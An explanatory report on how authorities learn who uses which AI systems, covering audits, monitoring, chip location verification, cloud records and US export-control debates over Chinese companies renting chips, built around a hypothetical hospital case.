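# How audits, monitoring and compliance rules show authorities who uses which AI systems

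## What there is to know about an AI system in use

Governments can influence the use of artificial intelligence in two broad ways. They can block access, for instance by refusing an export licence for chips or banning a product. They can also find out who uses which AI systems, where, for what purpose and under what constraints, and act on what they learn. *Visibility* means an authority's knowledge of these things, and an *authority* is a public body with legal power to demand information or impose duties, such as a health regulator. *Visibility leverage*, a descriptive label rather than an established term, means the influence an authority gains from this knowledge. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman draw a similar distinction in their work on global networks, between a chokepoint effect (limiting or cutting off others' use of a hub) and a panopticon effect (collecting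 the information that passes through it).

Most authorities know little of this at the start. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) observed in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments and the public receive very little information about how people use AI and what effects that use has.

### A hospital and its assistant

At a hypothetical hospital, doctors use an AI assistant to summarise patient records and draft letters. A software firm in the same country made the assistant, and it pays for access to the underlying model, which a developer abroad trained. The model runs on a US cloud company's machines in a data centre in a third country.

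The case is invented, but parts of it have real counterparts. Sheba Medical Center in Israel became OpenAI's first international hospital partner, according to PYMNTS's *Hospitals Follow Banks’ Playbook for Taming Generic AI* (2026). *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) also describes a hospital negotiating a contract for a doctors' chatbot, and some of the complications it raises appear below.

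The technical terms used here largely follow the glossary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped compile. A *model* is a program that turns inputs into outputs, and most current models learn how to do this from data. During this learning, called *training*, the developer runs large amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts its *weights*, the numbers that determine its output. Each time a doctor asks for a summary, the cloud company's machines feed the record into the trained model and compute an answer, a step called *inference*. The hospital has no copy of the model. The firm's software sends the request over the internet through an *API* (application programming interface), a set of rules by which one program calls on another, and receives text in return. The doctor uses a *system*, which combines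 the model with an interface, a link to the patient records, filters and other components.

A model is *open-weight* if its developer has put the weights online for anyone to download. A hospital could run such a model on its own machines. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that did this with Qwen3-235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital opened the assistant to everyone, and over five months 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it.

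In the invented case, the hospital is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the system to use in its own work, and its doctors are the *users*. The cloud company is the *cloud provider*. An *auditor* would be an outsider who examines the hospital or one of its suppliers against stated criteria, and the authority is the country's health regulator. Patients are also part of the chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls them recipients, people who experience what the AI does but have no part in producing it.

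The word "deployer" has different meanings in different texts. In the EU's AI Act, as set out in the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, it means an organisation that uses a system under its own authority, which is the hospital in the example. Reed and colleagues find that usage unhelpful and use the word for whoever adapts a model for a specific use, which is the software firm. The Act's term "provider" covers two parties in the example, since the developer provides a model and the firm provides a system. From here on, "deployer" has the EU meaning.

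### Five facts

Reed and colleagues conclude that no single actor in such a chain has a complete picture of how the whole works. An authority that wants a complete picture has to assemble it. For the assistant, that would mean establishing who operates the system, which model and version it contains, where it runs, what people use it for, and what constraints apply to it.

The hospital signed the contract, so it operates the assistant, while the firm and the cloud company run parts of it on the hospital's behalf. The operator is not always this easy to identify, because organisations do not always know what their own staff are doing. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) reported that a US healthcare organisation blocked an AI tool for clinical decisions in November 2026 after discovering that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient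 records. Before that discovery, the organisation could hardly have told a regulator about this use. Sheh and Geappen mention that staff may also start using AI without noticing, when a software update adds an AI-enhanced predictive keyboard to the tablet on which they fill in patient records.

The model and version matter because faults are specific to particular models. Sheh and Geappen point out that a hospital can watch for announcements of problems with a model if it knows what it has bought. They also show that listing one model on a form can mislead, with the example of a chatbot that normally uses a specialist medical model but silently switches to a generic one when the specialist model is unavailable. Even the correct name doesn't show what instructions the model has been given. Every organisation in the chain can add its own system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the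 model receives along with the user's request. These prompts can change behaviour significantly, and *Position is Power* (2025) warns that deployers and users will often be unaware of what others have added.

The assistant also operates alongside other systems. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a hospital scenario in which a speech transcription supplier changes its product. The change alters the data that another supplier's sepsis model depends on, and the model fails. Poor traceability may prevent any of the parties from isolating the cause. A regulator investigating the failure would need to know the versions of both products and when each changed.

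Where the system runs affects whose inspectors can enter the site. Yuksel's hospital has the machines on its own premises, while in the invented case they are outside the regulator's borders. But location alone reveals little about use. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about large concentrations of AI chips, whose owners mostly rent them out to customers.

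An AI system's official purpose can differ from what people use it for. Under the EU's Act, the "intended purpose" is the use intended by the provider, here the software firm, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If a doctor asks the assistant which of two patients to see first, that use may not appear in any of those documents. In Yuksel's pilot, summarising, finding information and drafting notes made up just over 70 per cent of interactions, so just under 30 per cent were for something else. An authority that records one purpose for a general assistant has probably recorded only the most common one.

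Both rules and software constrain how the system is used. Law on patient data binds the hospital, a licence sets the terms on which the firm may build on the model, and the developer's usage policy rules out certain uses altogether. Technical safeguards are part of the software. A filter that removes patients' names before any text leaves the country runs whether or not the doctor has read the rules, whereas a contract clause against sending names depends on people following it. A regulator who knows about the clause and the filter still needs to check whether people obey the clause and whether the filter works.

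*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines visibility more briefly, as information about "where, why, how, and by whom" certain AI agents are used. It defines an agent as a system that acts directly in the world towards long-range goals with little human direction. The hospital's assistant only summarises and drafts, so it would not count as an agent until the firm let it order tests or book beds. "By whom" matches the operator and "why" matches the purpose. "Where" could mean a data centre or a line of business such as finance, and "how" has to cover everything else.

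Chan and colleagues put versions and constraints on an "agent card", a bundle of information that can travel with an agent's identifier and may list the underlying system, the tools the agent can use and its permissions. Here, both are among the five main facts because a regulator's decision can depend on them. For example, a hospital using a system without the filter is a different case from the same hospital using it with the filter for the same purpose.

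Sastry and colleagues use "visibility" more broadly, to cover the development of AI as well as its use. They treat it as one of three capacities of government, alongside allocation (steering who gets to build what) and enforcement. The narrower sense is enough for the hospital, but a regulator worried about next year's models would want the broader one.

### Four ways of learning them

An authority can learn these facts through declaration, monitoring, audit or technical verification. The silent fallback is a good case for comparing them. Suppose the contract between the hospital and the firm forbids it, but it still happens a few nights each month, when the developer's model is overloaded and the firm's software switches to a cheaper one.

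A *declaration* is a statement by a responsible party. The hospital fills in a form, which can cover all five facts, including the system, the model and the purpose. The regulator learns what the hospital believes, or is willing to sign. A declaration takes little effort and is the most direct way to learn what the hospital intends the assistant to do. In the fallback case, the hospital sincerely but wrongly names the contracted model on the form.

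*Monitoring* is the continuous or repeated collection of data about a system in use, and it shows what happens from day to day. It typically produces a *log*, a time-stamped record of what the system did. A log will show the fallback if the firm's software records which model answered each request. Monitoring also helps make up for people's tendency to stop giving feedback. At Yuksel's hospital, staff sent in less feedback once the assistant had become routine, and Yuksel took this as a reason to add automated monitoring.

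The regulator usually gets such data second-hand. The EU's Act, for one, describes post-market monitoring as something that providers do. And the data may not contain what a regulator wants to know. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a publication of the US standards agency NIST, use "monitoring" for any type of measurement after deployment and sort it by the question behind it:

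- Does the system still work as intended?
- Does the service stay up?
- Is the system transparent to people and of high quality?
- Is it secure against attack and misuse?
- Does it comply with the rules?
- Does it promote human flourishing on a large scale?

They deliberately exclude measuring adoption, so a health regulator could not use any of the six to find out how many hospitals run such assistants. Even within that scope, they found after three workshops and a review of 87 papers that methods and terminology were still immature.

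An *audit* establishes whether the hospital or a supplier met a stated standard at the time of the check. The auditor reads the contract, finds the ban on fallback, samples the logs, and asks who at the hospital checks them. If nobody does, the auditor records that as a finding, even if no fallback occurred that month. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues lets an organisation audit itself, but this report uses the term only for audits by outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside audits of the leading developers. It excludes companies that only deploy or integrate other people's models, such as the hospital and the software firm, but it says that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited. Without that second audit, the hospital's auditor has to take the developer's model largely on trust.

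*Technical verification* tests a specific claim against evidence that does not rest on the claimant's word. For example, it could test whether the contracted model, which the log lists for every night in March, was the model that ran. An *attestation*, a signed statement that something is true, could settle this if the signature came from the chip and the chip were secure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into checking that declared uses are as described and checking that there are no undeclared ones. The same division applies to the hospital, where undeclared uses are harder to check for because no signature from the cloud company's chips can show that a doctor is not pasting records into some other tool on a phone.

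Baker and colleagues' methods are far from hospital practice, because they are meant for agreements between states and for operations that occupy thousands of high-end chips for months. The researchers expect parties to be able to get around the chip-based methods until research has advanced substantially. Scher and Thiergart (2024) stress in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that greater access, such as a physical inspection of a data centre, can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. This is of some help to a regulator, but less when the data centre is abroad.

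The four methods lean on one another. An auditor reads logs, and verification of declared uses needs a declaration to test.

### Visibility, transparency and interpretability

Visibility to an authority is easily confused with transparency to the public, and both are easily confused with understanding how a model works inside. Bengio and colleagues define the last two separately. Institutional transparency is the degree to which organisations publicly disclose information, and interpretability is the degree to which humans can understand a model's inner workings. Chan and colleagues also treat explainability as separate, but they consider "visibility" and "transparency" close in meaning and prefer "visibility" mainly because it seemed to them more common in regulation. Two cases suggest that visibility and transparency need separating as well.

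A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies with very large computing clusters to report the location and total computing power of each cluster to the federal government. Sastry and colleagues expected information from such reporting to be commercially and strategically sensitive and a target for spies, which is a good reason to keep it secret. If the government does keep it secret, it gains visibility without providing any transparency to the public. The same would be true if the hospital filed all five facts about its assistant confidentially with the health regulator. Even with the complete file, the regulator might not know why the assistant left a patient's allergy out of a summary.

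When a developer publishes a model's weights online, perhaps with the training data and test results, anyone with the skill can study its inner workings. This is about as much transparency as a developer can give the public, but it doesn't show who runs the model. People can install it on their own hardware, and Stein and colleagues note that such hosts would be small and scattered, which makes it difficult to collect data on use at scale. Yuksel's hospital is known to use a published model because Yuksel wrote about it. If another hospital had downloaded the same files and told nobody, its regulator could read everything Alibaba has published about the model and still not learn that the hospital uses it.

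## How observing AI use differs from blocking it

Requests from the hypothetical hospital's doctors go to a US cloud company's machines, along with requests from many other organisations. A government with power over that company could order it to stop serving the hospital, or let the service continue and order the company to hand over its records. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) sets out a general theory of these two powers. The theory was developed with banks and the internet in mind, so it needs some adjustment to fit AI.

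### Why networks grow hubs

In network theory, a network is a set of nodes (banks, computers, companies) and the ties between them. A hub is a node with far more ties than most. Farrell and Newman argue that the main economic networks have become more centralised over time, whereas many scholars had expected globalisation to spread power across such networks.

One reason is that newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many connections. In the simplest models, the chance is proportional to the number of ties, so a bank with twenty partners attracts new ones ten times as often as a bank with two. Many services also become more useful as more people join them. Central nodes learn more than others, which also makes them worth connecting to. A central exchange also needs far fewer links, since 11,000 banks would need about 60 million to reach one another directly but only 11,000 to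 reach a common centre.

Leaving an established hub is hard because a rival has to offer something better and persuade many users to move together. Hubs can form without political planning, since businesses build them to save money or win a market. Governments find other uses for them later. Most of the hubs are in rich industrial countries, especially the United States.

Large cloud companies are hubs too, but customers can leave them more easily than banks can leave the main messaging network. A bank that left would lose its connection to other banks, whereas a hospital can change cloud companies without persuading any other hospital to follow. The hospital stays mostly because of price and the trouble of moving. Farrell and Newman's theory excludes commodity markets that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure. The market for computing power could become more like these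 if enough companies sold it.

### The panopticon and the chokepoint

The panopticon effect is named after Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon, a building design that let one or a few people at the centre observe everyone else. A state with physical access to a hub, or legal power over it, needs to do little monitoring itself because private companies already collect records for their own purposes. Farrell and Newman think that what the state learns this way helps it understand its adversaries' intentions, counter their moves and negotiate with them. The chokepoint effect works by exclusion, which hurts because the excluded party has few other ways to reach the rest of the network.

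Before the First World War, Britain had the means both to observe trade and to block it. As the hub of world trade, finance and insurance, it could see where strategic goods were going. It also had a near monopoly on the communications infrastructure of international trade, and planned to use it to disrupt its enemies' economies. Germany responded to British control of the undersea cables by trying to develop wireless technology.

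To use either effect, a state needs jurisdiction over the hub. It also needs suitable domestic institutions, meaning laws and agencies that can give the hub orders, and norms that permit this. A state's institutions may suit one effect but not the other. EU privacy law, for example, limits the data that commercial internet providers may collect or store, which makes it harder for European governments to learn much from them.

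Farrell and Newman test the theory on two cases. The first is SWIFT, a cooperative that banks use to send each other payment instructions. A group of European and US banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by a New York bank. They put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. SWIFT authenticates the parties and records the exchange, so its files show who paid whom.

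Farrell and Newman conclude that the United States and its allies can use SWIFT both to observe others and to exclude them, as long as the allies agree. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury ordered SWIFT to hand over records of transfers, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under EU sanctions.

Their other case is the internet, which also became centralised, although early enthusiasts thought nobody could control it. About 300 cables carry 97 per cent of intercontinental traffic, exchange points in major cities handle most domestic traffic in the United States and Europe, and a few companies dominate online business. The United States can require these hubs to provide information without its allies' help, but it has no domestic institutions for demanding that they cut other states off. In the 1990s the Clinton administration chose to let the industry regulate itself.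 The government had an implicit veto over the body that manages domain names, but this was mainly a backstop against other states or international organisations taking it over.

Farrell and Newman set out only to show that their theory is plausible, and two cases are enough for that. AI chips add a combination that neither case has, because the United States has strong institutions for excluding others but weaker ones for observing them. The government has repeatedly widened its controls on advanced chip exports since October 2022, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. But the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, complained in *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) that the government lacks visibility into commercial clouds, and that cloud companies have no binding obligation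 to verify their customers or share what they know. Blocking has therefore been the easier power to use for AI chips, whereas observing was easier for the internet.

### How law makes a network observable

The existence of a hub does not by itself give a state access to the hub's records. *Constructing a global panopticon* (Heath, 2025) uses the history of SWIFT to argue that law intervened at critical points to create the conditions for states to get records from the network. It names four legal processes: herding, enclosure, legibility and jurisdictional politics. In their plain sense, these labels also fit AI.

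*Herding* suggests rules that drive users into one channel. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopoly, so SWIFT had to open its network more widely, and still more institutions came to depend on it. The Commission was enforcing competition law, but as a result more of the world's payments passed through one set of records. US chip controls have had a similar side effect. A Chinese company that cannot buy the best chips can rent them, and the company that rents them out keeps records.

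*Enclosure* suggests that an owner decides who gets access to something and on what terms. SWIFT's founders wanted a closed society of member banks with common standards. A developer similarly restricts access when it keeps a model's weights to itself and sells use of the model through an API, because every request has to pass through the developer's or a cloud company's machines. If the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer control access this way. The Biden administration tried to put export controls on some weights in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but the Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, including the category for model weights.

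*Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, by Alston and Carugati, uses *legibility* to mean what the state can reliably observe and act upon. A payment message is legible because it has a sender and a recipient. A doctor's conversation with an AI assistant is free text, so a regulator with a million of them would struggle to say how many concerned diagnosis.

*Jurisdictional politics* suggests a struggle over whose law applies to the hub. The hospital, the cloud company and the data centre are in three countries, and each country's government has some claim to the records. The hospital's regulator has the best reason to examine them but may have the weakest claim on the cloud company.

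### What observing can achieve without blocking

A government can do more than observe and block AI use. Farrell and Newman treat cutting off access as one power, but Sastry and colleagues divide it into allocation and enforcement, two of the three government capacities described earlier. Cutting off a company so that scarce chips can go to someone else is allocation, while cutting it off for breaking a rule is enforcement. Allocation can also mean giving, such as subsidising computing time for university researchers, which the idea of a chokepoint doesn't cover. Enforcement can also change how people use AI without cutting anyone off. For example, a regulator could read the hospital's logs, find the forbidden switch to a cheaper model and order the firm to stop it while the assistant keeps running.

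That is the kind of influence that visibility leverage is supposed to provide. The argument for it has five premises:

1. The activity passes through a hub.
2. The hub keeps usable records of it.
3. An authority can compel the hub to hand them over.
4. The authority can act on what it learns.
5. The observed party stays.

If all five hold, the authority gains lasting influence without cutting anyone off. Each is open to a serious objection.

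Much AI use does not pass through a hub, as when a hospital runs an open-weight model on its own machines. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that foreign companies can also hide the total size of a frontier model's training by spreading it over several clusters of machines. These gaps weaken the case for monitoring hospitals more than the case for monitoring the training of the largest models, because a hospital can buy the machines it needs, while a company hiding tens of thousands of chips has to coordinate their use across several providers.

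Where there is a hub, its records may contain little detail. Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect customers' privacy, though Tan points out that they have the technical means. They need to know whom to bill, but the name on the bill may belong to a shell company, and the amount doesn't show whether the customer trained a model or rendered a film. Better records are possible if someone pays for them and customers accept them.

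Borders and domestic politics limit what a government can compel. The hospital's regulator can give orders to the hospital and to the software firm, but probably not to a data centre abroad. Even at home, a government may lack the law it needs. Farrell and Newman observe that such laws are slow to change because people fear the state will use new powers against them as well as against foreigners. These limits vary by government. The United States already has jurisdiction over many of the hubs, so the obstacle for US authorities is more often a missing statute than a border.

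A more basic objection is that visibility leverage may just be an indirect form of chokepoint power, because the authority must be able to act on what it observes. If the hospital obeys only because the regulator could shut the assistant down, the regulator has used the records only to choose its target. This is a strong objection, because a regulator who wants obedience does need some sanction. In the internet case, a state can gain an advantage in dealing with adversaries by observing what it cannot block, but nobody has to obey it. The regulator's sanction can be much milder than exclusion, however, such as a fine or an order to correct a fault, and without records the regulator would not know whom to fine. Staffing is a separate problem. According to Tan, assessments by the US Government Accountability Office show that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls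 within the Commerce Department, is already stretched thin by checking hardware alone.

Finally, people who know that an authority is watching may go elsewhere. SWIFT's members had no comparable alternative, but cloud customers have more choice, and those with something to hide have the most reason to switch. This premise is also less likely to hold when the others do, because the more vigorously an authority compels records and acts on them, the more reason it gives people to leave.

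The argument works only if all five premises are true. An authority that is 80 per cent confident of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only about 33 per cent confident of the whole argument.

### Cases that are hard to classify

Suppose the health regulator lets the software firm sell its assistant to hospitals only if inspectors may read its logs. The regulator aims to observe and blocks nothing as long as the firm agrees, but the firm agrees because it would otherwise lose the market. The regulator has used a chokepoint to gain visibility. US export rules now contain a similar condition. In November 2026 BIS began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Morrison Foerster explains that qualifying buyers with US headquarters are exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter reports the transaction.

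Finance offers an older example of how an arrangement for relying on another country's supervision can end in exclusion. Authorities can recognise foreign market infrastructures, such as clearing houses, as adequately supervised and let them do business on that basis. *International Finance and the Geopolitics of Market Infrastructures* argues that these regimes, which were meant to help regulators cooperate, have become tools of jurisdictional power. One of its three cases is the EU's withdrawal of recognition for India, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

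An identity check at a cloud company mixes observing and blocking in another way. The check is meant to establish who the customers are, but the company also turns away anyone who cannot or will not identify themselves, even though nobody has decided that these people should not use AI. Some of them are criminals, and others may be dissidents or researchers without the right identity documents. The check also limits what the authority can conclude from the records, because the people it most wanted to find may be missing from them. They cannot use that company's machines, but the authority can no longer see whether they use AI elsewhere.

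Some regulators can both inspect a product and order it off the market, and the EU's AI Act gives authorities both kinds of power. If such a regulator asks the hospital's supplier for its logs, and the supplier fixes the fault before replying, it is hard to tell which power led to the fix. The supplier may have feared a recall, or it may not have known about the fault until the request prompted it to check. The distinction between observing and blocking is therefore more useful for classifying an authority's individual actions than for classifying authorities. A request for logs is an act of observation, even if the regulator making it can also order a recall.

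### Chinese companies and rented American chips

The choice between observing AI use and blocking it has arisen in Washington, where politicians and officials have argued for several years over whether Chinese companies should be able to rent chips that they may not buy. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia to train AI systems for finance and science. Tan describes this case and larger ones. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and in December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 chips.

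In May 2026, when Tan was writing, such rentals were legal even if the data centre was in the United States. Tan warns against drawing broad conclusions from the INF Tech case, because 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. Tencent's deal is more than six times as large.

Congress has tried to close the gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the use of controlled items over a network. According to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026), a foreign entity would need a licence from BIS to access such items remotely. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* page. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and CongressDocket's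 *Remote Access Security Act* page shows no action after 13 January. The bill will lapse unless the Senate passes it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

The bill is about blocking, but it would also produce a good deal of information about cloud customers. Tan expects that, if BIS used the new authority, cloud companies would have to verify that their buyers and end users were either unrestricted or licensed. To do that, they would have to identify all their customers, including those they are allowed to serve.

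One argument against such a law is that open access lets Washington observe Chinese AI. Cloud companies can monitor what their customers run, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect intelligence from US cloud companies about foreigners outside the country. If a Chinese developer trains its models on those companies' machines, US agencies might learn how capable the models are, and they would lose that opportunity if the developer were driven away. Tan presents this as a possibility and regards the value of the intelligence as an open question. Tan also reports a separate argument for waiting, which is that the United States can use the threat of a cut-off only once. This would be a reason to keep the threat in reserve even if monitoring revealed nothing.

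Companies can try to avoid US monitoring by renting data centres elsewhere. Tan thinks Chinese companies most likely prefer data centres in third countries because the US government has more legal and practical ability to collect intelligence within its own borders. If so, US authorities would learn least about the companies they have most reason to monitor. Tan is inferring the companies' motives, however, and concedes that there is much less information about Chinese rentals inside the United States. US authorities may also be able to monitor some data centres abroad, because the surveillance law applies to the company as well as to the building, and US cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Locally owned data centres would be harder to monitor.

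CNAS also replies that a government with no binding right to customer records does not get them just by leaving the market open. In its view, what cloud companies happen to know about their customers is no substitute for a structured system of verification and reporting. The intelligence agencies may see more than the Commerce Department does, but outsiders cannot judge how much. However much the government sees, the Chinese developer still gets its model. Supporters of controls think that is too great a concession, given that the same kinds of chips serve military projects. The window argument holds only if the intelligence is worth more than the computing power provided in exchange, and no one has published evidence that it is.

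Other proposals would give authorities more information without cutting off anyone's access. The Cloud Security Act, a bipartisan bill from June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). A company that chose not to look for misuse would have nothing to report. In August two senators proposed a yearly government assessment of China's chips, data centres and models, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). The assessment would not depend on Chinese companies renting anything from American ones.

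Without waiting for Congress, the administration introduced a BIS rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. One Nvidia B200, a Blackwell chip, scores roughly 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would total about seven times the threshold.

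Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Those that apply will tell the US government much about their customers. Enforcement against the rest will depend on someone discovering whom they serve. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports, for example, that Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to US chips. Because the licence requirement depends on what the seller knows, the block works only to the extent that sellers and officials can see who is using the machines.

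The rule also appears to leave Chinese companies free to rent chips in data centres inside the United States. It applies to exports and to transfers abroad, and Tan notes that a sale to a US company operating in the United States is not an export. Before the rule came out, Tan had warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to consider renting in the United States instead. Supporters of controls would call that a loophole, while people who think renting to Chinese developers helps the US observe them would see a benefit, because US agencies have the best chance of watching them there, unless the developers turned to Chinese chips.

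## What chip makers, data centres and cloud companies can see

The hospital's assistant runs on chips in a data centre, and a cloud company rents out their computing power. The chip maker, the data centre and the cloud company keep records for their own purposes. An authority could use these records to learn some of the five facts about an AI system: its operator, its model and version, its location, its purpose and its constraints. The records are most useful for learning where the system is and who is paying, and contain almost nothing about its constraints.

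### Chip sales records

A chip maker's invoice lists the buyer, the type and number of chips and the delivery address, so an authority that has the invoice can see where the chips first went. It has to infer who will operate them, because the buyer is often a server manufacturer or a distributor that will sell them on. The type of chip gives only a rough idea of the purpose. Someone who buys 2,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips almost certainly wants them for AI, but could be planning to train a model or to run a chatbot. The invoice doesn't show which model the chips will be used for or what constraints it will have, and that model may not exist yet.

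US law makes some of these records more informative. Factories that make chips to other companies' designs may know little about a new customer. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a Commerce Department rule, aimed to make these factories vet new customers and to improve reporting on those who might divert chips to forbidden destinations. A factory must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless there is a recognised way to show otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule in force since 19 November, leaves designers in restricted countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

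A chip maker's sales records go out of date when the chips move. A smuggler can buy chips through a company in a permitted country and send them on to China, and the records will still list the original address. To find out where the chips are now, someone has to inspect them in person or query them remotely.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the round trip takes. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server.

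If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is no more than 200 km away, because light in fibre cannot make a longer round trip in that time. The chip is usually much closer than that, since cables take detours and every machine on the way adds delay. These delays make the chip look further away than it is, never closer. An honest owner in Malaysia with a slow connection may therefore fail to prove where the chips are, but a smuggler in Shanghai cannot make them seem to be near Singapore, because Shanghai is about 3,800 km away and light needs 38 milliseconds for the round trip through fibre. Servers in several places can narrow the area down further.

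This works only if the key is secure. A smuggler who extracted it could have a small computer in Singapore answer for a chip in Shanghai. A slow answer is also weak evidence of smuggling, since network congestion can cause one too.

Even a perfect location check would not show who is using the chip. INF Tech's 2,300 chips, described earlier, were in Indonesia, where the company could legally rent them, so a location check would have found nothing wrong.

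### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Congress is close to requiring some form of check on exported chips. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and negotiators have now put it into the annual defence bill. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed the chip measures in early December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days. As of 9 December, the bill still needed final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

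The Act might not lead to checks by signal delay. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: inspections of facilities, attestations by companies, and signals from the chips. The blogger Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement and lets it choose the method.

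Rehman objects to the word "periodic" in the text's provision for inspections, and argues that inspectors should arrive at random or at very short notice, as they do at nuclear sites, so that owners can't move incriminating objects first. The comparison is imperfect, because these inspectors would be looking for chips that ought to be there, and it is harder to bring 2,000 chips back from China for a day than to hide something for a day. Still, an owner with a few weeks' warning could borrow similar chips, so inspectors would need to check serial numbers as well as count the chips. However, the word "periodic" doesn't prevent the department from ordering surprise visits.

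In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

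Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. On 30 November it announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in AI, such as CoreWeave and Lambda. The software uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they are authorised to be. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reported that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia will also send inspectors to sites, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026).

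All this information goes to Nvidia first. An authority gets it only if Nvidia shares it or a law compels Nvidia to. Nvidia has a commercial reason not to look too hard for violators, since every one it finds is a customer. But it has announced a new compliance chief who will report to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to the board, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

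The software also depends on the owner's cooperation. Someone who smuggled chips into China would not install it, or would keep the machines offline. But Nvidia can still learn something by comparing the chips that report in with its sales records. If it sold 2,000 chips to a neocloud in Malaysia and only 1,500 ever report in, it knows where to send an inspector.

### Data-centre operation

The company that runs a data centre knows where the machines are, how many there are and how busy they are. Both it and the electricity supplier can measure how much power they use. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips draws up to about 14 kilowatts, so 2,300 of these chips can draw roughly 4 megawatts. The company has to infer from these measurements what the machines are used for. It knows its own customers, but if a customer is a cloud company that rents the machines out again, it can't see who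 runs the AI system. It can't see the model or its constraints either, unless the customer discloses them. A landlord who provides only the building and the power knows even less.

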